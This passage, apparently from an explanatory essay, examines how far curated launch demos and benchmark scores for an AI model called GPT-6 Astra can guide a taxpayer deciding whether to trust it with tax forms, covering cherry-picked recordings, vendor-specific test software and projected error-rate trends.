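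OpenAI chose the examples for a product launch, so they presumably show the model doing well. This isn't dishonest, and OpenAI had described its earlier case studies of GPT-5 in science as "curated illustrations" and said they were not a systematic sample. A company can also choose the test conditions. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with OpenAI's own supporting software, but 62.7% with the standard software used for every company's models. The higher score is real, but it is relevant to a taxpayer only if her software helps the model as much with tax forms as OpenAI's did with puzzles.

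A viewer cannot tell from a recording of one completed form how many attempts came before it. A model that completes the form correctly a quarter of the time has a 94% chance of producing at least one good recording in ten attempts.

A taxpayer who uses an AI system at home has to catch its mistakes, as a safety driver does. She can read the form before she signs it, which gives her far more time than the safety driver in Tempe had. But if she wants help because she doesn't understand the form, she may not notice a wrong figure on it.

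A mistake on the tax form could cost her a penalty or a refund, though she can usually correct the return later. The form is therefore riskier than the apartment hunt, where a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes, but less risky than paying a stranger, which she may be unable to reverse.

The nearest evidence for cases that nobody picked for a launch is OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks on an ordinary computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, so it fell short on about 27% of the work. Its failure rate on tax returns could be much higher or lower, because OSWorld covers many other kinds of task.

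The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task, compared with 40 for GPT-6 Astra. The share of failures fell by a fifth between the two models, which came out roughly three months apart. At that pace, it would reach 10% in a little over a year and 1% in three to four years. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and a taxpayer would learn more from a count of the errors in a few hundred randomly chosen returns.
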